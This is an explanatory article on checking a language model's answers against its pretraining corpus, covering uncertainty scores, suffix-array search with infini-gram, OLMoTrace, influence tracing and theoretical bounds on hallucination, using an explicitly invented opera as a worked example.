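# Checking a language model's answers against its pretraining data

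## What does it mean to check an answer against a model's training data?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), adds one token to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts each next token better. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the pretrained model as having learned the distribution of language in the corpus, meaning which strings of words are likely there. Pretraining does not mark sentences as true or false, and the paper points out that any real corpus contains errors and half-truths.

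Checking an answer against a model's training data requires access to that data, which many companies keep secret. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the text behind its Olmo models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining text of Olmo 3 7B at 5.93 trillion tokens, or 23.7 terabytes. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later midtraining stage with a mix of 100 billion tokens that includes synthetic mathematics and code. All the stages after pretraining add roughly 195 billion tokens, about 3% of the pretraining total, so a search of the pretraining corpus covers nearly everything the model has processed.

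Text on this scale is now searchable. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses the search engine infini-gram to find stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in its training text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the process step by step. Anyone who doubts an answer can therefore run a corpus lookup, a search for the words or names in the question and the answer. The simplest version tests for co-occurrence, meaning whether a name from the question and a name from the answer ever appear within the same stretch of text, say 1,000 tokens. If they never do, the model probably had no text from which to learn the link, and the answer is suspect.

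### Confident errors, fabrications and conflations

Suppose that a corpus holds a few pages about an opera called *The Glass Ferry*. Ilse Marrant composed the music, Jon Petrak wrote the words, and the first night was in 1934. (The opera, the people and the answers that follow are all invented.)

A confident error is a wrong answer that the model gives with high probability and repeats when asked again. For example, the model might wrongly date the opera's first night to 1931 in all fifteen tries. A fabrication is a wrong answer that names something invented or asserts a link found nowhere in the corpus. For example, when asked for the composer, the model might answer "Tobias Wendelin", though no such composer exists. A conflation joins real things in a relation they do not have. For example, the model might name Jon Petrak as the composer, though he worked on the opera but wrote no music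 for it.

Confidence is separate from the other two. A model may name Wendelin every time, or name him once and somebody else the next time. Fabrication and conflation can also overlap, since a wrong answer can join two real people who never appear on the same page. In a co-occurrence check, that answer looks like a fabrication because the search finds no page with both names.

### What the model's own scores can tell

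The usual way to catch errors without a reference work is to measure the model's own uncertainty. Token-probability scores record how much probability the model gave to the words it produced, such as the geometric mean over the answer or the lowest single value. Entropy scores measure how widely the model spread its probability over alternative tokens at each step. Agreement scores compare several sampled answers to the same question. The best known, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same and then computes the entropy of the groups. Self-evaluation scores come from asking the model whether its answer is right. Hidden-state probes are small classifiers that researchers train on the network's internal activations. If a model repeats the same error every time, scores based on variation or low token probability rate the answer as reliable, because the answers don't vary and the model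 usually gives them high probability.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. It is SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of answers in group C and each group contains answers with the same meaning. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) converts it into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 − SE / log(m + 1), where m is the number of extra answers besides the original. With ten extra answers, the confidence is 0 if all eleven differ in meaning and about 0.71 if they split six to five. If all eleven agree, the confidence is 1, whether they all say "1934" or all say "1931".

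Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well scores such as semantic entropy separate wrong answers from correct ones on trivia and science questions. They took a model's main answer, sampled fifteen more, and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all sixteen meant the same. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that were not self-consistent, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on those that were.

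Part of that drop follows from the definition, because errors selected for perfect agreement must get high agreement scores. The drop for token probability, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63, is more informative because the selection doesn't guarantee it. Probes held up best, scoring 0.75 to 0.86 when the researchers trained and tested them on the same dataset. On the science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models, in a range from 1 to 72 billion parameters, made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more.

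Conflations seem to account for much of this. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete factual sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They sorted the wrong completions by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name inside the network and measuring how much the prediction changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning that the model had drawn on something it links with the name. Their example is "Chicago", which often appears beside Obama's name.

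For Llama, 1,406 of 8,787 errors were associated errors. Token probability did not separate these from correct answers (AUROC 0.49 for Llama and 0.46 for Mistral), but it worked well on unassociated errors (0.86 and 0.89). Probes on the last token scored 0.69 and 0.63 on associated errors, against 0.93 and 0.92 on unassociated ones. Associated errors were also more common for famous subjects. They made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most-viewed group of Wikipedia subjects and 1% for the least-viewed. Cheang and colleagues did not search a corpus, so their category matches conflation only roughly. Their results still suggest that a lookup will have trouble with famous subjects, because a famous name appears near many other names.

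The scores do better when errors of all kinds are counted together, but unevenly. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Chauhan and colleagues report that the lowest token probability had an AUROC of 0.80 with GPT-4o and 0.54 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement between samples, measured by whether the answers entail one another, had an AUROC of 0.83 with GPT-4o and 0.85 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A small classifier that combined many scores beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, but it needed at least a hundred or so labelled answers for training. These figures combine errors that vary between samples with errors that repeat, so a score can do fairly well overall and still fail completely on repeated errors.

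Token-level scores can also flag correct words as errors. In *Hallu Entity*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labelled 18,785 names, dates and other short units in ChatGPT biographies, 15% of which were wrong. They found that plain likelihood and entropy flag too many units as errors. One reason, given in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), is that a word may have low probability only because the model could have phrased the same thing another way.

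Some published results for probes look far better than any of this. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.998 on one question set, whereas Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024) reached about 0.8 with similar classifiers in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*. But the newer paper tested whether the network can tell that an answer it is given is truthful, which is a different task from judging an answer the model has just generated. The paper says that this setting favours probes over sampling.

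All these scores lack information from outside the model. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, add some by comparing a model's answers with those of other models of similar size. Among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, the other models disagreed significantly more with the wrong ones than with the right ones. Tan and colleagues similarly found that Llama 3.1 70B made the same repeated error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. A corpus lookup adds a different kind of outside evidence, the text from which the model learned.

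### In the corpus, in the model, in the world

Looking up a claim in the training corpus gives direct evidence only about whether the claim appears there. People easily confuse this with whether the model learned the claim and whether the claim is true.

A corpus supports an answer only if some of its text states the claim, and a page can contain all the words of a claim without stating it. Every page that credits Petrak with the libretto of *The Glass Ferry* has his name next to the opera's title, but none of them lists him as the composer. A search for the names still finds those pages, so a person or another model has to read them to decide whether they support the answer.

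Finding out whether a model learned a claim requires testing its behaviour, because a sentence can appear in the training data without the model learning it. In *HACK* (2025), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues tested for knowledge by asking the same question many times in a direct form. If the model was consistently right, they varied the prompt without changing its meaning and checked for wrong answers. Depending on the setting, 9% to 43% of these errors came with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also describes high-certainty errors that recur across settings. A model can therefore give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it can produce the right one and the training data may well contain it.

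To validate their sorting, Simhi and colleagues changed the network's activations to push it towards factual answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors on questions the model could answer and less than 8% of the errors on the rest. The internal signal of a correct answer also seems to depend on whether the model has the relevant knowledge. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that the signal tends to run from the question to the answer when the model has that knowledge, and to come from the generated answer alone when it does not.

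Checking whether an answer is true requires a source outside both the model and its training text. The word "hallucination" can obscure this. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and note that a common alternative definition is output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Their mathematical result covers both definitions only because they assume a corpus with no false statements, where no factual error can have support. With a real corpus, an answer can meet one definition but not the other. A model that repeats a popular myth is wrong but grounded in its data, while a model that correctly combines two facts from separate pages may be right even though no single sentence in the corpus supports its answer.

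### Four cases, two of them misleading

Suppose the lookup counts an answer as found when some passage in the corpus contains both the main name in the question and the name in the answer, and flags it otherwise. Since the answer itself can be right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Found in the corpus | Not found in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Passes, as it should | Flagged: a false alarm |
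| Wrong answer | Passes: a missed error | Flagged, as it should be |

The lookup misleads when it finds a wrong answer or misses a right one. It finds "Petrak" as composer, which is wrong, and it would also find any other falsehood that the corpus contains. It would miss the right answer, Marrant, if the pages that name her used only the opera's original title. A search for *The Glass Ferry* with her name would then return nothing, and the correct answer would be flagged. The check is designed to catch answers like "Wendelin", a name that appears nowhere near mentions of the opera.

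How often each outcome occurs decides whether the check is worth running. The detection rate, r, is the share of wrong answers that the check flags. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of right answers that it flags. A user who sees a flag wants to know something else, the precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are in fact wrong. It depends on r, on f and on the model's error rate b:

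precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

The first term, br, is the share of all answers that are wrong and flagged, and (1 − b)f is the share that are right and flagged. If b = 0.2, r = 0.5 and f = 0.05, then out of 1,000 answers the check flags 100 of the 200 wrong ones and 40 of the 800 right ones. Of the 140 flagged answers, 100 are wrong, so precision is about 71%. The 100 wrong answers that the check misses make up nearly 12% of the 860 unflagged answers.

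AUROC does not depend on b. For a yes/no check, with ties counted as half, it equals ½ + (r − f)/2, which is 0.725 in this example. This allows a rough comparison with the model-internal scores, but the overall detection rate can overstate the value of a lookup, as it can for those scores. If the model's answers already vary across samples on the 100 errors the lookup catches, sampling would have caught many of them without a corpus. The useful figure is the detection rate among confident errors alone.

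Precision also varies a lot between question sets, even if r and f stay the same. Chauhan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong on 46% of SimpleQA questions and 6% of HotpotQA questions. With r = 0.5 and f = 0.05, the formula gives a precision of 89% on SimpleQA and 39% on HotpotQA, where about three in five flags would fall on correct answers. Getting HotpotQA back to 71% would require a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%.

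## How can an answer be searched for in trillions of tokens?

Reading several trillion tokens for every question would take far too long, so search tools prepare an index in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the tool checks the middle of the index, sees whether the phrase comes earlier or later, and repeats this with the half that remains, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

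### Finding a phrase in a suffix array

This kind of list is called a suffix array. A suffix is the text from one token to the end, so a text of eight tokens has eight suffixes. Suppose the whole corpus is the line "Marrant wrote the music Petrak wrote the words", about the invented opera *The Glass Ferry*, and each word is one token. Sorting its suffixes alphabetically, ignoring capitals, gives this table.

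| Row | Starts at token | Suffix | Token just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Marrant wrote the music Petrak wrote the words | (none) |
| 2 | 4 | music Petrak wrote the words | the |
| 3 | 5 | Petrak wrote the words | music |
| 4 | 3 | the music Petrak wrote the words | wrote |
| 5 | 7 | the words | wrote |
| 6 | 8 | words | the |
| 7 | 2 | wrote the music Petrak wrote the words | Marrant |
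| 8 | 6 | wrote the words | Petrak |

The suffix array is the second column, the numbers 1, 4, 5, 3, 7, 8, 2, 6. Each number gives the position in the text where a suffix begins, so the array does not need to store the suffixes themselves. The last column belongs to a more compact index, described later. A search for "wrote the" goes as follows.

1. Row 4, near the middle, begins with "the music". That comes before "wrote the" in the alphabet, so rows 1 to 4 drop out.
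2. Row 6, near the middle of what remains, is "words". That also comes before "wrote", so rows 5 and 6 drop out.
3. Row 7 begins with "wrote the". Since row 6 did not, row 7 is the first match.
4. Row 8 begins with "wrote the" as well, and it is the last row.

Sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other, so all the matches are in consecutive rows. The number of these rows is the count, which is two here, and the second column gives the locations, tokens 2 and 6.

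A search for the false claim "Petrak wrote the music" starts at row 4, which comes after the phrase in the alphabet, leaving rows 1 to 3. Row 2 comes before the phrase, which leaves row 3, "Petrak wrote the words". Row 3 comes after the phrase, because "words" follows "music". The phrase would have to stand between rows 2 and 3, but no row lies between them, so the count is zero. The search also finds the longest opening part of the phrase that the corpus contains, "Petrak wrote the", which is the three tokens the phrase shares with row 3.

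Each look halves the remaining rows, so the number of looks grows slowly with the size of the corpus. Eight rows take about three looks, and a trillion rows take about 40.

### Infini-gram: seven bytes per token

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to some of the largest open corpora. Its index stores each token in two bytes, which is enough for a vocabulary of up to 65,536 tokens, and each pointer in the suffix array in five, for a total of seven bytes per token. The real index sorts by the tokens' code numbers instead of by spelling, which changes the order of the rows but not the method. The indexed corpora were Dolma (3 trillion tokens), RedPajama (1.4 trillion), the Pile (380 billion) and C4 (200 billion), about 5 trillion tokens in total.

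The index for RedPajama took about two days to build on one machine with 128 processors, and it fills about 10 terabytes. Before suffix arrays, people commonly stored a table of phrases with their counts. For the same corpus, a table of five-token phrases alone would take 28 terabytes and couldn't be used to look up longer ones.

Building the index requires holding the text in memory, so the researchers split a large corpus into shards, index each one separately and add up the counts at search time. Searching needs almost no memory, because the index stays on a solid-state disk and the program reads only the few spots that the binary search visits. On RedPajama, counting a phrase took 20 milliseconds or less on average, on a machine with eight processor cores and no graphics chips. Phrases of two tokens and of a thousand tokens took about the same time, because the computer reads 4 kilobytes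 from the disk at a time and comparing the tokens is fast.

### Joining two phrases with AND

A co-occurrence check searches for two phrases at once. In the toy corpus, a search for "Petrak wrote the music" finds nothing, but a search for "Petrak" AND "music" succeeds because the two words are adjacent, at tokens 4 and 5.

To answer an AND query, infini-gram finds the positions of each phrase and keeps the pairs that are close enough together. infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for the project's public search service, lists a default maximum distance of 100 tokens, which can be raised to 1,000. The choice of distance changes the counts. In an example from infini-gram's *Python Package*, the guide to running the engine on one's own machine, "natural language processing" and "deep learning" occur together 6 times within 100 tokens and 14 times within 1,000 in the 394-million-token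 validation part of the Pile. Documents in the 5-trillion-token collection average 857 tokens, so a 1,000-token window mostly tests whether both phrases are in the same document.

Common phrases cause a more serious problem. If a phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the engine by default examines a random sample of 50,000 and estimates the count from it. Users of the public service can raise this limit to 500,000, and a local copy has no fixed limit. In the guide's example, the default setting gives an estimate of 982,128 for how often "this" and "that" occur together, about twice the exact count of 480,107. Raising the limit to 500,000 lowers the estimate to 430,527.

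An overestimate does little harm if the check only tests whether a count is zero. A false zero is worse, and the search service's documentation lists "birds AND oil" as a query that can return one. Suppose a little-known composer appears in 40 documents, always near the word "Paris", and "Paris" appears in 5 million documents. A random sample of 50,000 of those documents covers 1%. The chance that it contains none of the 40 is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about two in three, so the check would usually flag a correct answer that 40 documents support.

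Each result includes a marker that shows whether the count is approximate, so a program can treat a sampled count of zero as inconclusive instead of as absence. The program can also avoid sampling by searching for the rarer name alone, which gives an exact count, then fetching each matching document and checking it for the other name.

### A smaller index that cannot join phrases

Seven bytes per token is a lot of disk space. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the space needed with the FM-index, a structure biologists use to search genomes. The FM-index drops the plain text and most of the suffix array, and keeps a compressed version of the last column of the table above, which lists the token just before each suffix.

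That column is enough to count how often a phrase occurs, by working from the phrase's last word to its first. To count "Petrak wrote the", we start with rows 4 and 5, the rows that begin with "the". Both have "wrote" in the last column, so "wrote the" occurs twice. Those two entries correspond, in order, to rows 7 and 8, the two rows that begin with "wrote". Their last-column entries are "Marrant" and "Petrak", so "Petrak wrote the" occurs once. Stepping backwards in the same way can rebuild any part of the text, so the index doesn't need a separate copy of it.

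The column compresses well because sorting tends to put equal entries together. Xu and colleagues store every 32nd entry of the suffix array and recompute the others when needed. They turned 45.6 terabytes of text into 20.1 terabytes of index, or 0.44 times the size of the text, which took 50 days of work for a single machine. For DCLM-baseline, a corpus of filtered web pages with 4.34 trillion tokens, the index takes 7.5 terabytes, compared with about 36 for the infini-gram version.

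The saving makes searches slower. Counting a string of up to ten characters took at most 0.4 seconds, but a string of 1,000 characters took 25 seconds on DCLM-baseline. Fetching 3,000 characters of a document took up to 4.5 seconds. More importantly for checking answers, Xu and colleagues call AND queries impractical with this index, because the program needs the position of each match to tell whether two are close together, and recomputing every position takes too long. Infini-gram mini therefore suits searches for whole phrases. To test for co-occurrence, a program would have to fetch the documents that contain one name and search them for the other, which is feasible only for rare names.

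### Which corpora the indexes cover, and what a local copy costs

By June 2026, infini-gram's public service covered the full training text of three models from the Allen Institute for AI, along with several open corpora.

| Index | Tokens | What the text is |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct (one index each) | 4.61 trillion each | All the text that each model trained on, including the later stages |
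| DCLM-baseline | 4.34 trillion | Filtered web pages, about 94% of the tokens behind OLMo 2 32B Instruct |
| Dolma 1.7 | 2.60 trillion | An open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI |
| RedPajama | 1.39 trillion | An open imitation of the corpus behind Meta's first LLaMA models |
| The Pile | 383 billion | The corpus behind the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models |
| C4 | 198 billion | Web pages |

The list had no index for Olmo 3. An index of the 5.93 trillion tokens in Olmo 3 7B's pretraining corpus would take up about 42 terabytes at seven bytes per token.

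infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* lists DCLM-baseline, the Pile and seven monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from January to July 2025. Together these come to 83 terabytes of text. A match in one of the snapshots shows that a phrase was on the web at that time. It does not show that any particular model trained on it. For models with secret training data, every one of these indexes is at best a substitute.

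Running many checks, or using wider windows and larger samples than the public service allows, requires a local copy of the index. Under the seven-byte rule, an index of 4 trillion tokens takes 28 terabytes, but the actual downloads are somewhat larger. The index of DCLM-baseline, which has 4.34 trillion tokens, takes 33 tebibytes (about 36 terabytes), or 8.4 bytes per token. Three of the downloads have token counts that add up exactly to that of the full training text of OLMo 2 32B Instruct. Together they take about 35 tebibytes, and downloading them costs a little over $3,000 at the guide's quoted transfer price of roughly $0.09 per gigabyte. The guide strongly recommends storing them on solid-state disks. Infini-gram's licence allows universities and non-profit institutions to use the software but forbids commercial use.

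### Tokens, spelling and capital letters

Both tools look for exact strings, and the same name can appear as many different strings. Infini-gram splits the query into tokens and finds only text that is split in the same places. A search for "a", for example, counts the word "a" but not the letter inside other words. Infini-gram may therefore miss a name that follows a bracket or a hyphen, if the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) divides the name differently there. People who run a local copy have to tokenize their own queries. If they use a different tokenizer from the one used to build the index, their token numbers will stand for other words and the counts will be meaningless.

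Infini-gram mini works on characters, so it has no such boundaries, but it can overcount because a search for "oil" also finds "boil" and "turmoil". Both tools are case-sensitive, so a search for "The Glass Ferry" misses a page that has the title only as "THE GLASS FERRY".

With infini-gram, a user can search for several spellings by joining them with OR. The engine applies OR before AND, the reverse of the usual convention in logic, so a user can enter "Ilse Marrant OR I. Marrant AND The Glass Ferry OR THE GLASS FERRY" to find either form of the composer's name near either form of the title. An alias that the user doesn't list can still cause a false alarm.

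### How OLMoTrace traces a whole answer

Infini-gram needs a query, so someone has to choose which words of an answer to look up. OLMoTrace instead takes the model's whole response as input. It runs after the model has finished and does not change the answer. Liu and colleagues describe how it works in five steps.

1. Find the maximal matching spans. These are the stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training text and do not lie inside a longer matching stretch. A span may not run past the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word.
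2. Keep the unusual ones. The tool estimates how common each span is by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, a figure called the span unigram probability. It keeps the spans with the lowest values, one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Retrieve documents. For each remaining span, the tool fetches up to ten passages that contain it, picking ten at random if there are more.
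4. Merge. The tool joins overlapping spans into one highlight, and passages from the same document into one entry.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. The query here is the user's prompt together with the response. Users see the documents in this order, with colours for high, medium and low relevance.

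The first step is the slowest. A response of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 possible spans, and looking up each one separately would take too long. OLMoTrace instead runs one search for each starting token, 458 in all, using the text from that token to the end of the response. This long string is almost never in the corpus, but the neighbouring rows in the suffix array show how much of its beginning is, just as row 3 did for "Petrak wrote the music". In the production system, each search takes about 40 steps with two disk reads per step in each of 12 shards, or about 960 reads per token. A disk that can do 80,000 reads a second therefore handles 100 tokens in about 1.2 seconds.

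The filter in the second step favours spans with rare words as well as long spans. Ten common tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus together have a span probability of 10⁻²⁰. Four rare tokens that each make up one millionth of the corpus have a span probability of 10⁻²⁴, so the filter ranks the shorter span higher. When the developers ranked spans by length instead, the tool returned less relevant documents.

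The first three steps took 4.46 seconds per response on 98 conversations from the Allen Institute's own use of its models, where responses averaged 458 tokens. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. About 63% of first documents scored 2 or 3, so more than a third were off topic or too general.

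A human expert rated an earlier version of the tool at 1.90 and 1.43. GPT-4o rated the same version slightly lower, at 1.73 and 1.28, but mostly agreed with the expert on which documents were better (a rank correlation of 0.73). The developers then used GPT-4o's scores to choose the final settings, which may have slightly inflated the final scores. The scale also measures only topic, so a document about the right opera that names a different composer could score 3.

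### Why a highlighted span is not corpus support

In one OLMoTrace example, the model writes "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and the tool highlights the whole clause because it occurs word for word in the training data. The user can open the documents that contain it and, for most pretraining documents, follow a link to the original web page. This is close to the best case because the matching text contains the entire claim. Liu and colleagues still recommend reading the document and checking its source, because words can mislead out of context and some web pages are unreliable. A search typed by hand might have missed these pages, since most writers would put "Space Needle" and "World's Fair", which matches a different set of pages.

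Most highlighted spans contain only part of a claim, and the merging step can hide this. If a model answers "Petrak wrote the music" and the corpus is the eight-token text above, the maximal matching spans are "Petrak wrote the" and "wrote the music". They overlap, so if both survive the filter, OLMoTrace joins them into one highlight over a false sentence that appears nowhere in the corpus. The developers warn against reading the retrieved documents as "supporting evidence or citations for the LM output".

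Long matches are more informative than short ones, but they can lack the answer too. Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini to look for exam questions in training corpora, counting a question as present if at least 80% of its 50-character strings occurred in the corpus. By this measure, DCLM-baseline contained 27.7% of a sample of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers use to compare language models. A language model then sorted the matches from all the exams they tested. In 82.6% of the matches in DCLM-baseline, the question appeared with its correct answer, and in another 2.1% the answer was worded differently. But in 10.9% the correct answer was missing, and 1% were coincidences, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?" appearing in an unrelated piece of dialogue. This overlap also affects any test of a corpus lookup on public question sets, because correct answers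 pass more easily when the corpus contains the exam and its answers than they would on new questions.

A missing highlight is weak evidence as well. The filter discards most spans, and a true statement in fresh wording may match nothing longer than a few words. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) measured how much small changes in wording hurt this kind of matching. They took fragments of code from a known collection, replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, as a programmer or a model might rename variables, and checked how high OLMoTrace ranked the original file among 100,000. Their measure was mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if the right source always comes first and 50% if it always comes second.

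On fragments of 60 tokens, about six lines of code, OLMoTrace scored 44.3% and Gurioli and colleagues' own system scored 89.6%. Their system uses a neural network to find the 100 most similar files, then compares short overlapping pieces of each with the fragment. With only 7 tokens, OLMoTrace was ahead, 26.1% to 10.5%, because such a short fragment rarely contains a renamed word. In longer fragments, each renamed word breaks the match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many files. In ordinary prose, a date in another format or a name with an added initial would have the same effect. Gurioli and colleagues call the OLMoTrace test preliminary, and their own system's scores seem to come from a mixture in which only about half of the fragments had gone through the renaming procedure. That probably widens the gap somewhat, but raising the chance of replacing a name from 10% to 60% lowered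 their system's score by only 4 points on average, so the mixture can't explain most of the gap.

### Text that matches and text that influenced the model

Even a document that states the claim may have had little to do with the model's answer. OLMoTrace treats matching text as likely to be influential, which Liu and colleagues present as a rule of thumb. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested how closely matching and influence are related. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and chose 5,415 facts, such as the country in which Carleton College is located. For each fact, they searched all 365 million training passages in two ways.

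The first search method was BM25, which uses only the words in the text. The second was the researchers' own method, TrackStar, which uses the model's gradients. A gradient is the set of small changes to the model's internal numbers that training on a piece of text would produce. TrackStar computes a gradient for every passage and for the correct answer, then ranks the passages by how closely their gradients point in the same direction as the answer's.

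The researchers then tested whether the passages each method found stated the fact and whether they affected the model. For the first test, they used a language model to judge the passages and calculated the mean reciprocal rank of the first one that stated the fact. BM25, the word search, did better, scoring 0.687 to TrackStar's 0.338. For the second test, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. TrackStar, the gradient method, did better, with an average increase of 2.11% compared with 0.83% for BM25.

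The same pattern appeared in a smaller test with Wikipedia sentences. Training on sentences known to state the fact raised its probability by 0.52%, while training on TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%. One extra training step is an imperfect measure because it shows what a passage would add to a finished model, not what it contributed during the original training. If the model learned a fact early and thoroughly, its probability may have little room left to rise. The gap between passages that state a fact and passages that influence the model also seems to shrink with scale, as TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often for larger models and after longer training.

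A word search is the right tool for checking whether the corpus states a claim, but it is a poor guide to why the model gave the answer. The gradient method comes closer to explaining that, but its index for C4 takes 87 terabytes, about 60 times as much as the infini-gram index of the same corpus.

Chang and colleagues also examined the 1,592 facts the model got wrong, retrieving the ten passages that most influenced each wrong answer. In 28.5% of cases, at least one of the ten stated that answer, but many of these answers were actually correct. For example, the model gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as "actor", while the reference answer was "comedian". Most of the influential passages matched only part of the question or the answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from loose associations.

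Such guesses can also be correct. When the researchers asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the passage that most influenced its answer was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Searching for Shumye's full name would not have found that page.

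## Why should counts in the training data say anything about errors?

In a corpus lookup, a count of zero is a warning. Kalai and Vempala (2024) provide the theoretical grounds for this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They proved that a pretrained model that predicts text well must produce false statements of a certain kind at a minimum rate, which is close to the share of training statements whose fact occurs exactly once.

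The result covers arbitrary facts, which follow from no rule, such as a person's birthday, but not systematic facts. A model that has learned how numbers are ordered can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it.

### How facts seen once predict facts never seen

We can treat the training text as a random sample of true statements. The missing mass is the chance that the next statement from the same source gives a fact that the sample lacks. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, from 1953, is the number of facts that occur exactly once in the sample divided by the number of statements in the sample.

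A fact with probability p is absent from n statements with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. It occurs exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected share of statements whose fact occurs only once. The two amounts differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost 1 for any rare fact.

The second ingredient is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in natural text. Such a model has to give unseen statements at least roughly the probability that unseen facts have in real text. If it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, nearly all of that probability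 goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets, this gives

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where M is the Good–Turing estimate and n is the number of training documents. For a large corpus and a type of fact with many wrong alternatives, the last two terms are tiny. The proof needs these assumptions:

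- Each document states at most one fact, and the documents are independent samples from a source that doesn't change.
- The training text contains no falsehoods.
- There are far more possible falsehoods than facts.
- Given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.
- The model generates text without a prompt.

The first two are simplifications, and the errors in real text would probably make matters worse. The fourth matters most for a lookup. Kalai and Vempala also prove a weaker version in which some unseen statements can be more likely than the average by a fixed factor.

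The bound depends on the type of fact. If half of all posts about lunches give a fact found nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Titles of published articles usually appear in several places, such as reference lists and authors' web pages, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Models still do, and Kalai and Vempala offer limited model capacity as one explanation.

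### An example with birthdays

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of somebody's birthday. Of these, 80 million concern well-known people whose birthdays each appear many times, and 20 million each concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is the share of statements in the second group, which is 20%, even though that group includes most of the people.

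By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the training data lack. For each of them the model can only guess among 365 dates, and 364 are wrong. The theorem for this case is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the number of wrong answers per question, N is the number of training statements and δ is the calibration error. With E = 364 and N = 100 million, the two middle terms come to 0.5% and 1.5%, so the model errs on at least 18% of questions, less δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model errs on at most about 20.1%, so the bound is nearly exact here.

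A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, because the training text does give people's birthdays.

In this example, the errors fall on people whose birthdays never appear in the training data, and the number of birthdays that appear once only indicates how many such people to expect. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that models get wrong the facts they have seen once. It is also of little direct use for confident errors. A calibrated model would spread its guesses across the calendar, so asking again would usually produce another date. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, they got three different wrong dates. Repeated sampling would expose an error like that without a corpus.

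### The "Is it valid?" problem

Kalai and colleagues derive the birthday bound from a more general argument that turns a language model into a classifier. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are random falsehoods, and the classifier must label each one as valid or not. A language model can take this test without further training. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is now the number of possible falsehoods, and rejects it otherwise. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

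error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof takes four steps.

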